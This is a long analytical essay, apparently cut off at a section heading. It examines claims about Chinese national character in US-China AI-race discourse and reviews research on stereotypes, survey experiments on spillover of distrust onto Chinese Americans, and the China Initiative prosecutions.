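Some talk about the AI race relies on claims about what Chinese people or Chinese civilisation are supposedly like. These claims can be hostile, admiring or merely careless. When Washington and Beijing argue over export controls or military plans, by contrast, they can point to things that someone did or ordered.

### The "Yellow Techno-Peril"

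Kerry McInerney studied this language in detail in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024). She followed American coverage of the race in 2022 and 2023 as a research fellow for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. She set daily Google alerts for eight phrases, such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", and skimmed the headlines for relevant articles. She read these alongside official documents such as the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president.

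McInerney argues that this coverage presents a contest between two states as a clash of civilisations. The political scientist Samuel Huntington made that phrase famous in 1993, when he predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between large cultural groups. He thought these conflicts would be hard to settle because they arise from people's identities, which can't be changed. Someone who sees the AI race this way has little reason to negotiate, since no concession by Beijing would remove the cause of the conflict.

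McInerney also argues that the coverage revives older fears of Asia. The "Yellow Peril" is the fear that East Asian peoples will invade or dominate the West, and it lumps together a country's government, its economy and everyone who shares its ancestry. David Morley and Kevin Robins used a newer term, "Techno-Orientalism", in 1995 for how Westerners had come to imagine Japan, as a country so advanced that the future seemed to belong to it, with people who were somehow robotic. McInerney thinks that people have since come to apply both ideas to China.

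The Japanese example helps her case because Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and an American ally, so the conduct of a hostile party-state can't explain why Americans feared its car makers. The fear also affected people who weren't Japanese. In 1982 two men with ties to Detroit's car industry beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, and a witness heard one of them blame him for lost American jobs.

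Several of McInerney's quotations are plainly about populations. Craig Smith, a journalist who worked with the AI commission, traced China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius, and wrote that its citizens accept limits on their liberties "with a docility that surprises Western observers". He didn't consider that people may look docile because the state jails those who protest. In 2023 Lieutenant General Richard Moore of the US Air Force said he expected American military AI to be more ethical than its rivals' because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass". An air force's restraint depends more on its rules, lawyers and commanders than on its country's main religions.

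McInerney also shows that Chinese people, as well as their government, are cast as a threat. In 2018 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, called China a "whole-of-society" threat. He may have meant only that Chinese intelligence uses professors and businesspeople as well as its own officers, but the phrase covers everyone. Donald Trump went further at a private dinner that year. A guest heard him say that "almost every student" from one country, which the guest took to be China, was a spy. About 360,000 Chinese students were then enrolled in the United States, and no evidence has come close to showing that almost all of them were spies.

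Close reading of this kind can show that certain language exists, who used it and how it resembles older language, but not how common it is. McInerney chose articles for their relevance and doesn't report how many had no racial content, or compare them with coverage of a rival such as Russia. Her method also can't show what readers take from such articles, which would require surveys or experiments. She doesn't claim to know what the writers privately believed.

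Some of her readings are also strained. She treats the language of winners and losers as part of the pattern, but Americans spoke the same way about the Soviet Union. She links a think tank head's remark that Sputnik had awakened America's "animal spirits" to the idea of biological competition between races. Economists have used that phrase for business confidence since Keynes. Her argument is stronger when writers name a people or a civilisation than when they merely want to win. She accepts criticism of the party's authoritarian rule as legitimate, and asks writers to explain abuses such as those in Xinjiang by politics, economics and racial ideology instead of by Chinese culture.

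### Kiron Skinner's remark of 2019

At a Washington forum on 29 April 2019, Kiron Skinner, then the State Department's director of policy planning, called the rivalry with China "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology". She found it striking that the United States would, for the first time, face "a great power competitor that is not Caucasian", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Policy Leader Unfairly Criticized as Racist, Supporters Say*.

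The remark is historically wrong, because the United States fought a world war against Japan. Skinner's intent is less clear. Skinner, who is African American, went on to say that the foreign policy establishment was "more homogenous than probably it should be", according to Moguldom, a business news site. Abraham Denmark, a former Pentagon official, criticised her severely but didn't think she had shown racial animus.

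Denmark (2019), in *Problematic Thinking on China from the State Department's Head of Policy Planning*, was more troubled by Skinner's wider argument than by the remark itself. Skinner had described the Cold War as "a fight within the Western family", because Marx was German and his ideas belonged to Western thought. She argued that this had allowed the United States to use human rights against Moscow, notably through the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement between the Western and Soviet blocs, which she said was "not really possible with China".

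Her prediction depends on Chinese people being unresponsive to the idea of human rights. Against this, Denmark cited Sun Yat-sen's programme of 1911, the democracy protests of 1989, the Charter 08 manifesto, the Hong Kong protests of 2014 and Taiwan's democracy. He also noted that China's constitution enshrines Marxism, so the party could also be counted in Skinner's Western family. Her argument matched the party's own line that human rights are a Western idea unsuited to Chinese culture, and so conceded the point on which China's dissidents most need support from American officials.

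Skinner wanted the State Department to produce something like Kennan's "X" article for China. But Kennan's remarks about the "oriental mind" show that he didn't see the Soviet leaders as members of a Western family. Denmark cites other scholars who point out that many Americans in the Cold War thought Russia lay outside Western civilisation, and that Huntington put it in a separate Orthodox one. If Russia was seen as alien while it was the main rival and as family once China had replaced it, then judgements about civilisation depend on the rivalry and can't explain it.

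### DeepSeek's release and a slide at NeurIPS

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to alarm American investors and officials. Soon afterwards Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, told analysts that "we are at war with China". *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) opens its criticism of the whole debate with his remark.

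Sankar's remark is a poor example of her complaint. He exaggerated in a way that suited his company, but he was describing a conflict between countries and said nothing about what Chinese people are like. The allegation that DeepSeek trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models is also a poor example, because it is a charge against one company and investigators can look for evidence of it. It would become a claim about national character only if someone added that copying is what the Chinese do.

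Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) argued for tighter chip controls without making claims about Chinese character. He wrote that DeepSeek's researchers seemed smart and curious, and that he didn't regard them as adversaries. His concern, as in his later essays, was the Chinese government, which they had to answer to.

A less guarded example came a month earlier, in a talk that was not about the Chinese government. On 13 December 2024 Rosalind Picard, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. According to The Tech's *Prof. Rosalind Picard apologizes for comments at the 2024 NeurIPS conference* (2025), one slide quoted a Chinese student whom a top university had reportedly expelled for using AI. The student explained, "Nobody at my school taught us morals or values." At the bottom of the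 slide Picard had added, "Most Chinese who I know are honest and morally upright."

A member of the audience asked why Picard had mentioned nationality in this example and in no other. She answered that if the school wasn't teaching morals, the problem applied to many people there. One student, who had an obvious motive to blame the school, is weak evidence for that. She gave no figures on how often Chinese students, or any others, cheat. Her note about honest Chinese people suggests she foresaw the generalisation and wanted to prevent it, but it drew the audience's attention to the honesty of the Chinese in general.

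The NeurIPS organisers said in *Our Commitment to Respect, Inclusivity, and Upholding Our Values* (2024) that Picard's remarks had "needlessly singled out Chinese scholars and perpetuated harmful stereotypes" and broken the conference's code of conduct. She apologised the day after the talk. In *NeurIPS: An apology and commitment to moving forward* (2024), she called the detail "unnecessary, irrelevant to the point I was making". In a separate apology to the NeurIPS community, she said she had removed it from the slide.

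MIT's graduate student union and its association of Chinese students thought the first apology inadequate and published an open letter on 16 December that gathered 1,166 signatures. Two days later Picard added that Chinese and Chinese American colleagues often face "deliberate ethnic stereotyping that feeds an atmosphere of mistrust". Her first apology had nevertheless identified the basic mistake, which was to cite a nationality as evidence for a point that was just as strong without it.

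### Natural harmony and indifference to privacy

Flattering claims about national character need evidence as much as insulting ones do. In his speech at the party's centenary in 2021, Xi said that the Chinese nation had pursued peace, concord and harmony for more than 5,000 years and "does not carry aggressive or hegemonic traits in its genes". In the same speech, he dismissed attempts to divide the party from the people.

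Xi Jinping's claim that China lacks a gene for hegemony has no basis in genetics. The People's Republic fought India in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, and those decisions are better evidence about its future conduct than a philosophical tradition is. Foreigners sometimes make a gentler version of Xi's claim, that a culture of harmony will make Chinese AI cooperative. But harmony has also been an official slogan, and Chinese internet users joke that a censored post has been "harmonised", which suggests that at least some of them distinguish the government's idea of harmony from their own. Anyone who is reassured by the idea of a peaceful national character will also have trouble objecting when someone else describes that character as warlike.

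The claim that Chinese people don't care about privacy is more specific, and surveys can test it. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said in 2018 that Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy and often willing to trade it for convenience. Many Chinese internet users objected angrily. The claim is useful both to a company that collects data and to a government that watches its citizens, because it suggests that people don't mind being monitored.

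There is some evidence that attitudes differ between countries. Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel, in *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), surveyed internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States and found that acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany. But people can accept a technology and still worry about its risks. In 2019 a research centre attached to a Guangzhou newspaper, the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, surveyed about 6,000 people. About 74 per cent wanted the option of proving their identity without a face scan, and most worried about leaks of their data. The respondents weren't a random sample of the country, so the survey is better evidence that people have these concerns than of how many do.

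Chinese citizens have also acted on that concern. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park that had begun to require face scans from members, and a court ordered the park to delete his facial data. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak, writing for the AI Now Institute, complain that accounts of China "as a monolith" erase such resistance, and mention a thriving public debate in China about facial recognition in housing complexes. However, suing a wildlife park is much safer than suing the Ministry of Public Security, so the shortage of public protest against state surveillance may reflect the danger of protesting as much as people's attitudes to privacy.

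### Comparing national stereotypes with measured personality

In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) tested whether people's beliefs about a typical member of their own culture matched the personalities of its actual members.

The researchers asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to rate the typical member of their culture on 30 five-point scales, such as anxious to calm. The scales covered the five dimensions that most personality psychologists use: neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The researchers then compared the average ratings with results from a standard questionnaire that measured the same 30 traits in real individuals. These results covered 11,479 people from 47 of the cultures, rated by others who knew them, and 25,732 people from 30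 of the cultures who rated themselves.

When the researchers averaged people's answers, they found a broadly shared stereotype within each culture, but it was almost unrelated to the population's measured personality. Across all the traits, the median correlation between belief and measurement was 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Stereotypes also exaggerated differences. People imagined the typical German-speaking Swiss as 28 points more conscientious than the typical Indonesian, on a scale with an average of 50. The largest gap between any two cultures in the ratings of real people was 8 points. Canadians and Americans had similar measured personalities but nearly opposite stereotypes of themselves.

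The Chinese results fit the pattern. Students in mainland China rated their typical compatriot 43.5 for openness to experience, among the lowest scores in the study. People who rated actual Chinese individuals put them at 50.1, almost exactly average. This counts against the old claim that the Chinese are unimaginative, though the stereotype came from only 47 students. The mainland students' picture of a typical compatriot also did not resemble Hong Kong students' picture of theirs, even though most people in both places share an ancestry.

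Terracciano and colleagues tested people's beliefs about their own nation, not Americans' beliefs about Chinese people. But outsiders usually know fewer members of a nation than its citizens do, so they have less reason to trust their impressions. The researchers also didn't measure loyalty to a state.

Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, argued that the questionnaires were at fault. People rate their own conscientiousness by comparing themselves with those around them, so a punctual person in a very punctual country may describe herself as average. The researchers looked for signs of conscientiousness that didn't depend on self-ratings, including the accuracy of public clocks. These signs closely matched national stereotypes but did not match the questionnaire scores.

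If they are right, the 2005 comparison used a bad measure, at least for conscientiousness. But the outside signs they used may also be unreliable. Rich countries tend to have accurate clocks and efficient post offices, and people may call a nation hard-working because it is rich. The stereotype would then describe a country's wealth and institutions rather than its people's personalities.

McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, replied with new data from 3,323 people in 26 cultures, and again found only a weak relation between stereotype and measured personality. They argued that if people compared themselves only with their compatriots, every country would come out average, but three sets of measurements showed consistent differences between countries. They also cited a study in which people from 21 cultures rated the same fictional characters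 and used much the same standard of conscientiousness. Robert McCrae helped write the questionnaire and earns royalties from it, so he has an interest in the outcome. The team accepted that stereotypes about age and sex differences are often fairly accurate.

Personality also seems to vary much less between nations than within them. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, analysed 130,602 online questionnaires from 22 countries and found that country accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation. The questionnaire was in English, so it may have missed people whose personalities differ more.

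Even a real difference in averages would be a poor guide to an individual, and an employer would learn far more about a candidate from an interview or a reference. The largest gap that Terracciano and colleagues found in the ratings of real people was 8 points. If scores in both countries follow a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 10 points, a person picked at random from the lower-scoring country would still be more conscientious than one picked at random from the other country about 29 per cent of the time.

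### Support for the party

Chinese officials could reply that the party and the people belong together because the people support the party. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government a great deal or quite a lot. If respondents answered honestly, that figure is hard to reconcile with Pompeo's claim that the people were "completely distinct" from the party.

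Many probably did not. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, tested this with list experiments, which let people express an opinion without stating it directly. The Hoover Institution explains that respondents in one group see three neutral statements, those in another see the same three plus a sensitive one, and each person says how many they agree with. If the averages were, hypothetically, 1.4 and 2.0, the difference of 0.6 would mean that about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, although the researchers wouldn't know which individuals do.

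When Carter and her colleagues asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party. Support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent in list experiments, which ask how many statements respondents agree with but not which ones. The researchers regard even this as an upper bound. Anyone who agrees with none of the four statements still reveals that he doesn't support the party, so a cautious respondent might claim to agree with one. In Russia, a similar experiment found support for Vladimir Putin only about 7 percentage points lower than direct questions did.

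Other list experiments also find that most people support the government. Hickel's *Support for government in China* lists estimates of 62 per cent for trust in national leaders, 66 per cent for confidence in the national government and 77 per cent for support of the central government. An earlier experiment found only 4 percentage points of concealment. These estimates differ partly because the questions differed, and list experiments have wide margins of error. It is also hard to say which groups support the party most. Lü and Yang found that researchers often can't tell in advance whether concealment overstates or understates a link with political trust.

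On this evidence, the party seems to have less support than it claims but probably still has a majority. So Beijing is right to object when an American official talks as if the whole population were waiting to be freed from the party. It also has reason to suspect a motive behind such talk, since Pompeo wanted the Chinese people to help change the party's behaviour. But the objection doesn't prove Xi's stronger claim that party and people can't be separated. If 65 per cent of those aged 16 and over support the party, about 400 million do not, and they can't vote it out or safely campaign against it.

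The case for separating a government from its people therefore has to hold even for people who sincerely support their government. It does, because support is an opinion about a particular government, not a character trait. A trait such as conscientiousness is fairly stable and shows up in many parts of a person's life, while support depends on what the government does, what people hear about it and what alternatives they can imagine. In 1964, about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what was right most of the time. In recent years only about a fifth have, but few people would conclude that Americans' personalities had changed that much.

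Chinese opinion also seems to respond to people's circumstances rather than reflect a fixed national loyalty. Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jessie Turiel, in *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020), analysed surveys taken between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose to 93 per cent, a figure that Chinese diplomats have quoted, but was much lower for local government. The surveys asked direct questions, so people hiding their dissatisfaction may have raised the totals. But the researchers also found that attitudes responded to changes in people's material well-being, and they warned that slower growth or pollution could erode support.

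Psychologists who compare personality across countries also find political behaviour hard to interpret. Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023), in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, report that one of the questionnaire items that best distinguish cultures is whether people like to stand for the national anthem. They point out that the question probably means something different in a dictatorship than in a democracy, so different answers needn't reflect different personalities.

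Support for a government also doesn't imply support for everything it does. A farmer may credit the party with a new road and a pension and never have heard of its hacking units, and an engineer may admire its industrial policy and still refuse to steal for the party. If an engineer says she would hand over her employer's secrets, the employer should take that seriously as evidence about her, and should do the same with an engineer from any other country.

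## Whether distrust of a government spreads to people: surveys and experiments

People can accept that a government's acts reveal little about its citizens and still think worse of those citizens as the government's reputation declines. Researchers call this spillover. The best way to test for it is a survey experiment, in which people are randomly assigned to read different messages and then all answer the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the messages.

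In experiments, stories about Chinese spying or growing Chinese power appear to lower Americans' opinions of people with Chinese or other Asian ancestry, usually by a little. Reminders that Covid came from China mostly have no effect. One experiment has compared blaming "the Chinese government" with blaming "China" and found a large difference.

### "China" or "the Chinese government"

The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, paid for that experiment. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,021 American adults in May and June 2025 (Committee of 100, *State of Chinese Americans 2025 Survey Methodology*, 2025). Participants read an invented news article about intellectual property theft, which blamed "China" in one version and the "Chinese government" in the other.

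*Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington's tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) reports that 28 per cent of those who read about the Chinese government had a "very favorable" opinion of legal immigrants from China, compared with 14 per cent of those who read about China. In the first group, 21 per cent thought people of Chinese descent were much more loyal to the United States than to China, compared with 11 per cent in the second. Collitt had expected this result, explaining at the survey's launch that the word "China" may implicate the Chinese people in what their government does (Bick, 2026, Northwest Asian Weekly).

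Chance probably doesn't explain these gaps of 14 and 10 percentage points. The survey's margin of error is 4.15 points for the whole sample. If half the sample read each version, the margin for a difference between the halves would be about 7 points.

The gaps are harder to interpret. The published figures cover only the most positive answer, so the change may have come from people who moved from "somewhat" to "very" favourable, while hostile people kept their views. Collitt and his colleagues also report no comparison group that read nothing about theft, so both versions may have made opinions worse, with the "China" version having the larger effect. The Committee of 100 speaks for Chinese Americans and would welcome this result, so researchers without a stake in it should repeat the experiment.

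### Spying, influence and military rise

Three hiring experiments show which kinds of bad news about China do harm. About 2,000 Americans read short pieces on world events. The last piece, chosen at random, covered Chinese espionage in the United States, the Chinese government's regulation of religion, economic rivalry or another China topic. Participants then rated 18 fictional applicants for an entry-level job. All were born in the United States, but their names and photographs suggested different ethnic backgrounds.

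*Collateral Damage* (The Diplomat, 2025) reports that people who had read about espionage rated Chinese American applicants lower on traits such as friendliness and trustworthiness when the job was marketing analyst or IT specialist at a government contractor, but not when it was history teacher. Pieces about China's domestic policies had no effect on the ratings of any applicant. On this evidence, people can read about repression in China without thinking less of Chinese Americans. The researchers describe the bias they found as limited in size and scope.

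Francis-Tan, in *How does the perception of China impact Americans’ attitudes towards Asian Americans?*, describes three experiments of the same design. He concludes that the findings fit racial prejudice less well than "statistical discrimination", which means judging an individual by what one believes about the average of a group, without necessarily disliking the group. The difference between jobs supports this reading, since a history teacher has little access to secrets, but the lower friendliness ratings don't, since a spy would have good reason to be friendly. The espionage story also lowered the ratings of Russian American applicants, which suggests a vaguer suspicion of anyone linked to a rival country. Under either explanation, an employer can't learn from a story about Chinese spies what share of Chinese Americans spy.

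Tan and Tao (2024), in *COVID-19, Perceived Foreign Interference, and Anti-Chinese Sentiment*, tested a different message on 544 Australians and 597 Americans in mid-2022. About half read that, according to "some people", the Chinese government had tried to extend its influence through its ties to the Chinese community. All participants then rated the trustworthiness of Chinese Australians or Chinese Americans from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.13 among Australians who read the message and 3.37 among those who did not, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among Americans, the averages were 3.38 and 3.52. The American result is weak, because a gap that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time even if the message had no effect.

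Tan and Tao infer that Australians are more sensitive to such messages, but the difference between the two gaps is too small to support that with samples of this size. Their message also claims that the Chinese community has ties Beijing can use. The experiment therefore shows that people trust a group less after hearing an accusation that involves it, which is not quite the same as distrust of a government spreading to people without such an accusation.

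Another experiment tested the effect of describing China's rise without blaming anyone for it. In 2021 Ralston, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, gave more than 1,200 Americans passages saying that the United States was in decline relative to China, either in its economy, its military strength or its prestige. Those who read about China's military rise scored 4 per cent higher on a scale of resentment toward Asian Americans than people who read nothing about decline. The effect is small, but the passages resemble ordinary political talk about China, which Americans hear repeatedly.

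*Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* analyzes CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020 and finds that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. In the paper's experiment, such stories increased support for hawkish policy and resentment toward Asian Americans, especially among Republicans. It made no difference whether the stories showed China threatening the United States or another country, so fear for one's own safety can't be the whole explanation.

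### Reminders of where Covid came from

*The Politicization of COVID-19 and Anti-Asian Racism in the United States* (Kim 2023) reports a May 2020 experiment that analysed answers from 1,852 white, Black and Hispanic Americans. One group read about sales of pet products, a second read about the spread of Covid in the United States, and a third read the same Covid text with a note that the virus originated in China. The three groups gave nearly the same answers about Chinese and Asian Americans on every measure. The experiment had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as a fifth of a standard deviation.

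In an earlier experiment, in June 2021, Tan and Tao had half of their participants read that the pandemic had begun in Wuhan and that the Chinese government had made it worse by covering up the virus for months. All participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt toward temporary residents from China and toward citizens and permanent residents with Chinese heritage. Americans who had read the message gave the temporary residents an average of 55.1, and those who had not gave them 55.5. Ratings of the citizens and permanent residents did not differ significantly either, and the results in Australia were similar.

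These results don't rule out spillover. By May 2020 nearly every American knew where the virus had come from, so one more reminder may have added nothing. Kim acknowledges this, and also that some people may have hidden their prejudice. The message in Kim's experiment also failed to increase support for hard-line policies toward China. If the message didn't make people more hostile to Beijing, the experiment couldn't show whether such hostility spreads.

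Tan and Tao cite a contrary result from a 2021 experiment by Dhanani and Franz. Messages stressing Covid's connection with China and its economic damage worsened attitudes toward Asian Americans, but messages about the danger to health did not.

### Whether prejudice comes first

Kim suggests that racial attitudes are fairly stable and shape how people respond to events, instead of the other way round. If so, prejudice against Asian Americans could make people more hostile toward Beijing.

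In the same researcher's five surveys from 2020, people who resented Asian Americans more, for instance by agreeing that Asian Americans make the job market too competitive, were more willing to accept military force against China. Support for force was 5 to 14 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of resentment, after controlling for party and political ideology. Resentment had no consistent link with views on foreign policy unrelated to China.

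A survey in October 2021 added a question about Japan, which told participants that Japan was competing fiercely with American technology companies and that some people accused it of stealing the companies' technology. The same resentment predicted support for tariffs and sanctions on Japan about as well as it predicted hawkish views on China. Japan is not a party-state, so a party-state's conduct can't explain this result, just as it can't explain the fear of Japanese car makers in the 1980s.

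These surveys measured both attitudes at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Inkstick's *What Racial Bias Has to Do With War* describes slightly more informative evidence. Using white Americans' answers to a long-running election survey between 1986 and 2016, it links prejudice against Black Americans to more hawkish views on foreign policy, including on China. Beijing's conduct can hardly have caused that prejudice, so either the prejudice affects views of China or some broader outlook produces both.

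The same problem affects an otherwise neat experiment by He and Xie (2022), in *The moral filter of patriotic prejudice*. In May 2021 they showed about 4,000 American adults the same photograph of a man, with a description that randomly placed him in Beijing, Tokyo or New York. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated his trustworthiness 4.79 in Beijing, 5.10 in Tokyo and 5.12 in New York. His appearance can't explain the difference, so people rated him lower for living in China.

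The gap between the Beijing and New York versions was 0.19 points among the third of participants who considered China least threatening, and 0.54 among the third who considered it most threatening. One would expect this pattern if fear of the government spread to its citizens. But He and Xie did not randomly vary how threatening participants found China, and participants who already distrusted Chinese people may have been more likely to call China a threat.

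Ratings also varied with local politics. In counties that voted heavily for Donald Trump in 2016, people rated the man about equally wherever he lived, mainly because they trusted the Asian American version less than people elsewhere did. In strongly Democratic counties, people were warmer toward all three versions but rated the man in Beijing lower than the other two, so they distinguished among East Asians but still thought less of a man for living under a government he hadn't chosen.

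Causation can run both ways. The correlations suggest that prejudice makes some people more hostile to Beijing, while the experiments show that stories about China's spying and military rise can increase suspicion of people. A politician who stresses the threat from China may therefore attract people who are already prejudiced and create some new suspicion.

### Attacks and lost custom during the pandemic

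Survey experiments measure what people say shortly after reading a few sentences, so economists and other researchers had to look for comparisons in ordinary records to find out what people did during the pandemic.

In *Can Social Media Rhetoric Incite Hate Incidents?* (2022), Andy Cao, Jason Lindo and Jiee Zhong studied Trump's "Chinese Virus" tweets, which began on 16 March 2020. Reported incidents against Asian people rose sharply after the first tweets. Because the pandemic was also getting worse that week, Cao, Lindo and Zhong compared counties that had supported Trump in 2016 with counties that had supported Hillary Clinton, which excludes the effect of any cause that affected every county equally. They estimated that incidents rose by 4,000 per cent in the Trump-supporting counties, over and above the rise in the others.

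That figure is so large partly because reported incidents had been very rare. The method also assumes that without the tweets, incidents would have followed the same trend in both kinds of county. That might not hold, because schools and businesses were closing in the same week and Trump's supporters may have reacted differently to the closures. The comparison is still fairly good evidence that the president's words mattered, but not of how many attacks they caused.

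*The Cost of Anti-Asian Racism during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), by Justin Huang and colleagues, used mobile phone location data to compare visits to Asian restaurants with visits to similar restaurants serving other food. This controlled for the general collapse in eating out. Asian restaurants had 18.4 per cent less traffic, which the researchers estimated cost them $7.42 billion in revenue in 2020. The researchers thought that customers blamed Asians collectively and often couldn't tell one Asian group from another. Some of the gap may have another cause, such as Asian customers starting to stay at home earlier. But the losses were larger where Trump had more support, which we wouldn't expect if that were the cause.

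News coverage may also have contributed. *COVID-19 coverage linked to rise in anti-Asian sentiment, especially among Trump supporters* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that linked less favourable attitudes toward Asians to the severity of the pandemic and to the amount of national coverage, especially when it associated the virus with China. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide, because places and periods with many deaths also differ in other ways.

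These findings can be true even though Kim found no change in attitudes. Very few people commit attacks, so a president's words could embolden some who are already hostile without changing the average answer in a survey.

The pandemic findings may not apply to rivalry over AI, because someone afraid of infection may avoid a Chinese restaurant without thinking about the Chinese government. Fear of losing an AI race is about secrets and loyalty, so it is more likely to affect engineers and students than restaurant workers, and to show up in hiring more than in restaurant revenue. The experiments on job applicants are therefore a better guide to its effects. The pandemic was also a sudden shock, whereas rivalry over AI could affect careers for decades without a visible spike.

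### Views of China and suspicion of Asian Americans

If distrust of Beijing drives suspicion of Asian Americans, the two should rise and fall together. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for their opinion of China since 2005, when 35 per cent viewed it unfavourably. The STAATUS Index, an annual survey of attitudes toward Asian Americans, began in 2021 and asks respondents whether Asian Americans are more loyal to their country of origin than to the United States.

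| Year | Unfavourable opinion of China (Pew) | Asian Americans more loyal to country of origin (STAATUS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 76% | 20% |
| 2022 | 82% | 33% |
| 2025 | 77% | 40% |

Unfavourable opinions of China and suspicion of Asian Americans' loyalty both rose between 2021 and 2022. Unfavourable opinions peaked at 83 per cent in 2023 and then fell slightly, while suspicion reached twice its 2021 level. By 2025, Americans' improved opinion of China had not made them less suspicious of their fellow citizens. Suspicion may take longer to fade, and there are too few survey readings to settle the question.

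Even a close match would not have shown that one attitude causes the other. The pandemic or a president's speeches could affect both, and the people who turned against China might not be the ones who doubted Asian Americans' loyalty. Pew also asks about "China", so each respondent has to decide whether that means a government, a country or a people.

The level of suspicion also depends on the question. In the Committee of 100's survey, 27 per cent said that people of Chinese descent in the United States were more loyal to China. The STAATUS Index figure for Asian Americans that year was much higher, at 40 per cent, although one would expect hostility toward Beijing to affect Chinese Americans more than other Asian Americans. The two surveys used different wording, so a change within one series is more informative than a comparison between them.

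### How much careful wording can do

*The State of Chinese Americans 2024* (Chan, Leung and Collitt, 2024) reports that 61 per cent of Chinese Americans surveyed said the American news media's language about China made strangers treat them worse. People who suffer discrimination often know a good deal about it, but they usually can't tell whether news coverage caused a stranger's rudeness.

The Committee of 100's experiment gives some direct support for writing "the Chinese government" when the government is meant, which is also more accurate. However, Tan and Tao's message about foreign influence named the Chinese government too, and trust still fell, at least in Australia. The message went on to involve the Chinese community, much as Pompeo named the party and then accused Chinese students. A writer who wants to avoid spillover therefore also has to watch what the rest of the sentence says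 about people.

Careful writing may not prevent all spillover, since resentment rose even though Ralston's passages blamed nobody. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, notes that attacks on Asian Americans kept increasing under Joe Biden, whose administration was much more conscious of racial equality than Trump's. It attributes the attacks partly to the rivalry between the two countries, although victims may also have become more willing to report them.

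None of these experiments tested a message about AI. The nearest comparisons are the stories about espionage and China's military rise. Judging by the results for job applicants, warnings about Chinese spies in AI laboratories would probably harm Chinese American engineers more than reports of AI surveillance in Xinjiang would.

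## The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

Suspicion of Chinese Americans does more harm when it comes from prosecutors than when it comes from employers. The China Initiative was a US Justice Department programme to counter economic espionage by the Chinese government. By the time the department ended it, many scientists of Chinese descent believed they were its real target.

### The purpose and Wray's phrase

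Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the initiative on 1 November 2018. The Department of Justice (2021) described its purpose as countering Chinese threats to national security, including hacking, the theft of trade secrets and covert influence on American politics. The department justified the focus on China by saying that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of its trade secret cases had at least some connection with China.

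One of the initiative's goals was a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", the Justice Department's term for researchers whom China had drawn into passing on technology. Beijing does use such people, but without a professional spy's training or handler, they look much like any other researcher. Investigators looking for them are likely to start with people who have ties to China, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

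Wray had used the same term in February 2018, when Senator Marco Rubio asked him at a hearing about the risk from Chinese students in advanced science and mathematics. Wray replied that nearly every FBI field office was seeing professors, scientists and students collect information for China. He then called China a "whole-of-society" threat and said the United States needed a whole-of-society response, in which universities and companies would join the intelligence agencies in guarding against theft. In a 2020 speech at the Hudson Institute, he said the threat was not about the Chinese people, and certainly not about Chinese Americans. But in 2018 he was answering a question about students, and he didn't say how many he had in mind.

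### From spying to disclosure forms

The Justice Department never defined what made something a China Initiative case, so journalists at MIT Technology Review built a database from its announcements and from court records. In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao counted 77 cases. Only 19 of them, about a quarter, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both spying for a foreign government and ordinary theft of trade secrets. Of the 148 people charged, 130 (88 per cent) were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted 40, including those who pleaded guilty.

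The journalists also found that the programme had shifted towards "research integrity" cases, which usually concerned whether scientists had told universities and funding agencies about their Chinese posts and grants. These made up 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020, up from none in 2018.

Funding agencies have good reason to ask about foreign money, since a second employer may be paying for the same work or have a claim on the results. But a scientist who leaves a Chinese post off a form may be hiding something, or may have misunderstood the form or thought the post too minor to list. Agencies had long handled such omissions with letters and corrections. Prosecutors can find omissions more easily than stolen secrets, which may help explain the shift to prosecution. In December 2021 Andrew Lelling, who had brought two of the best-known cases as US attorney in Massachusetts, wrote that the initiative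 had drifted and in some ways lost its focus.

### What would show bias

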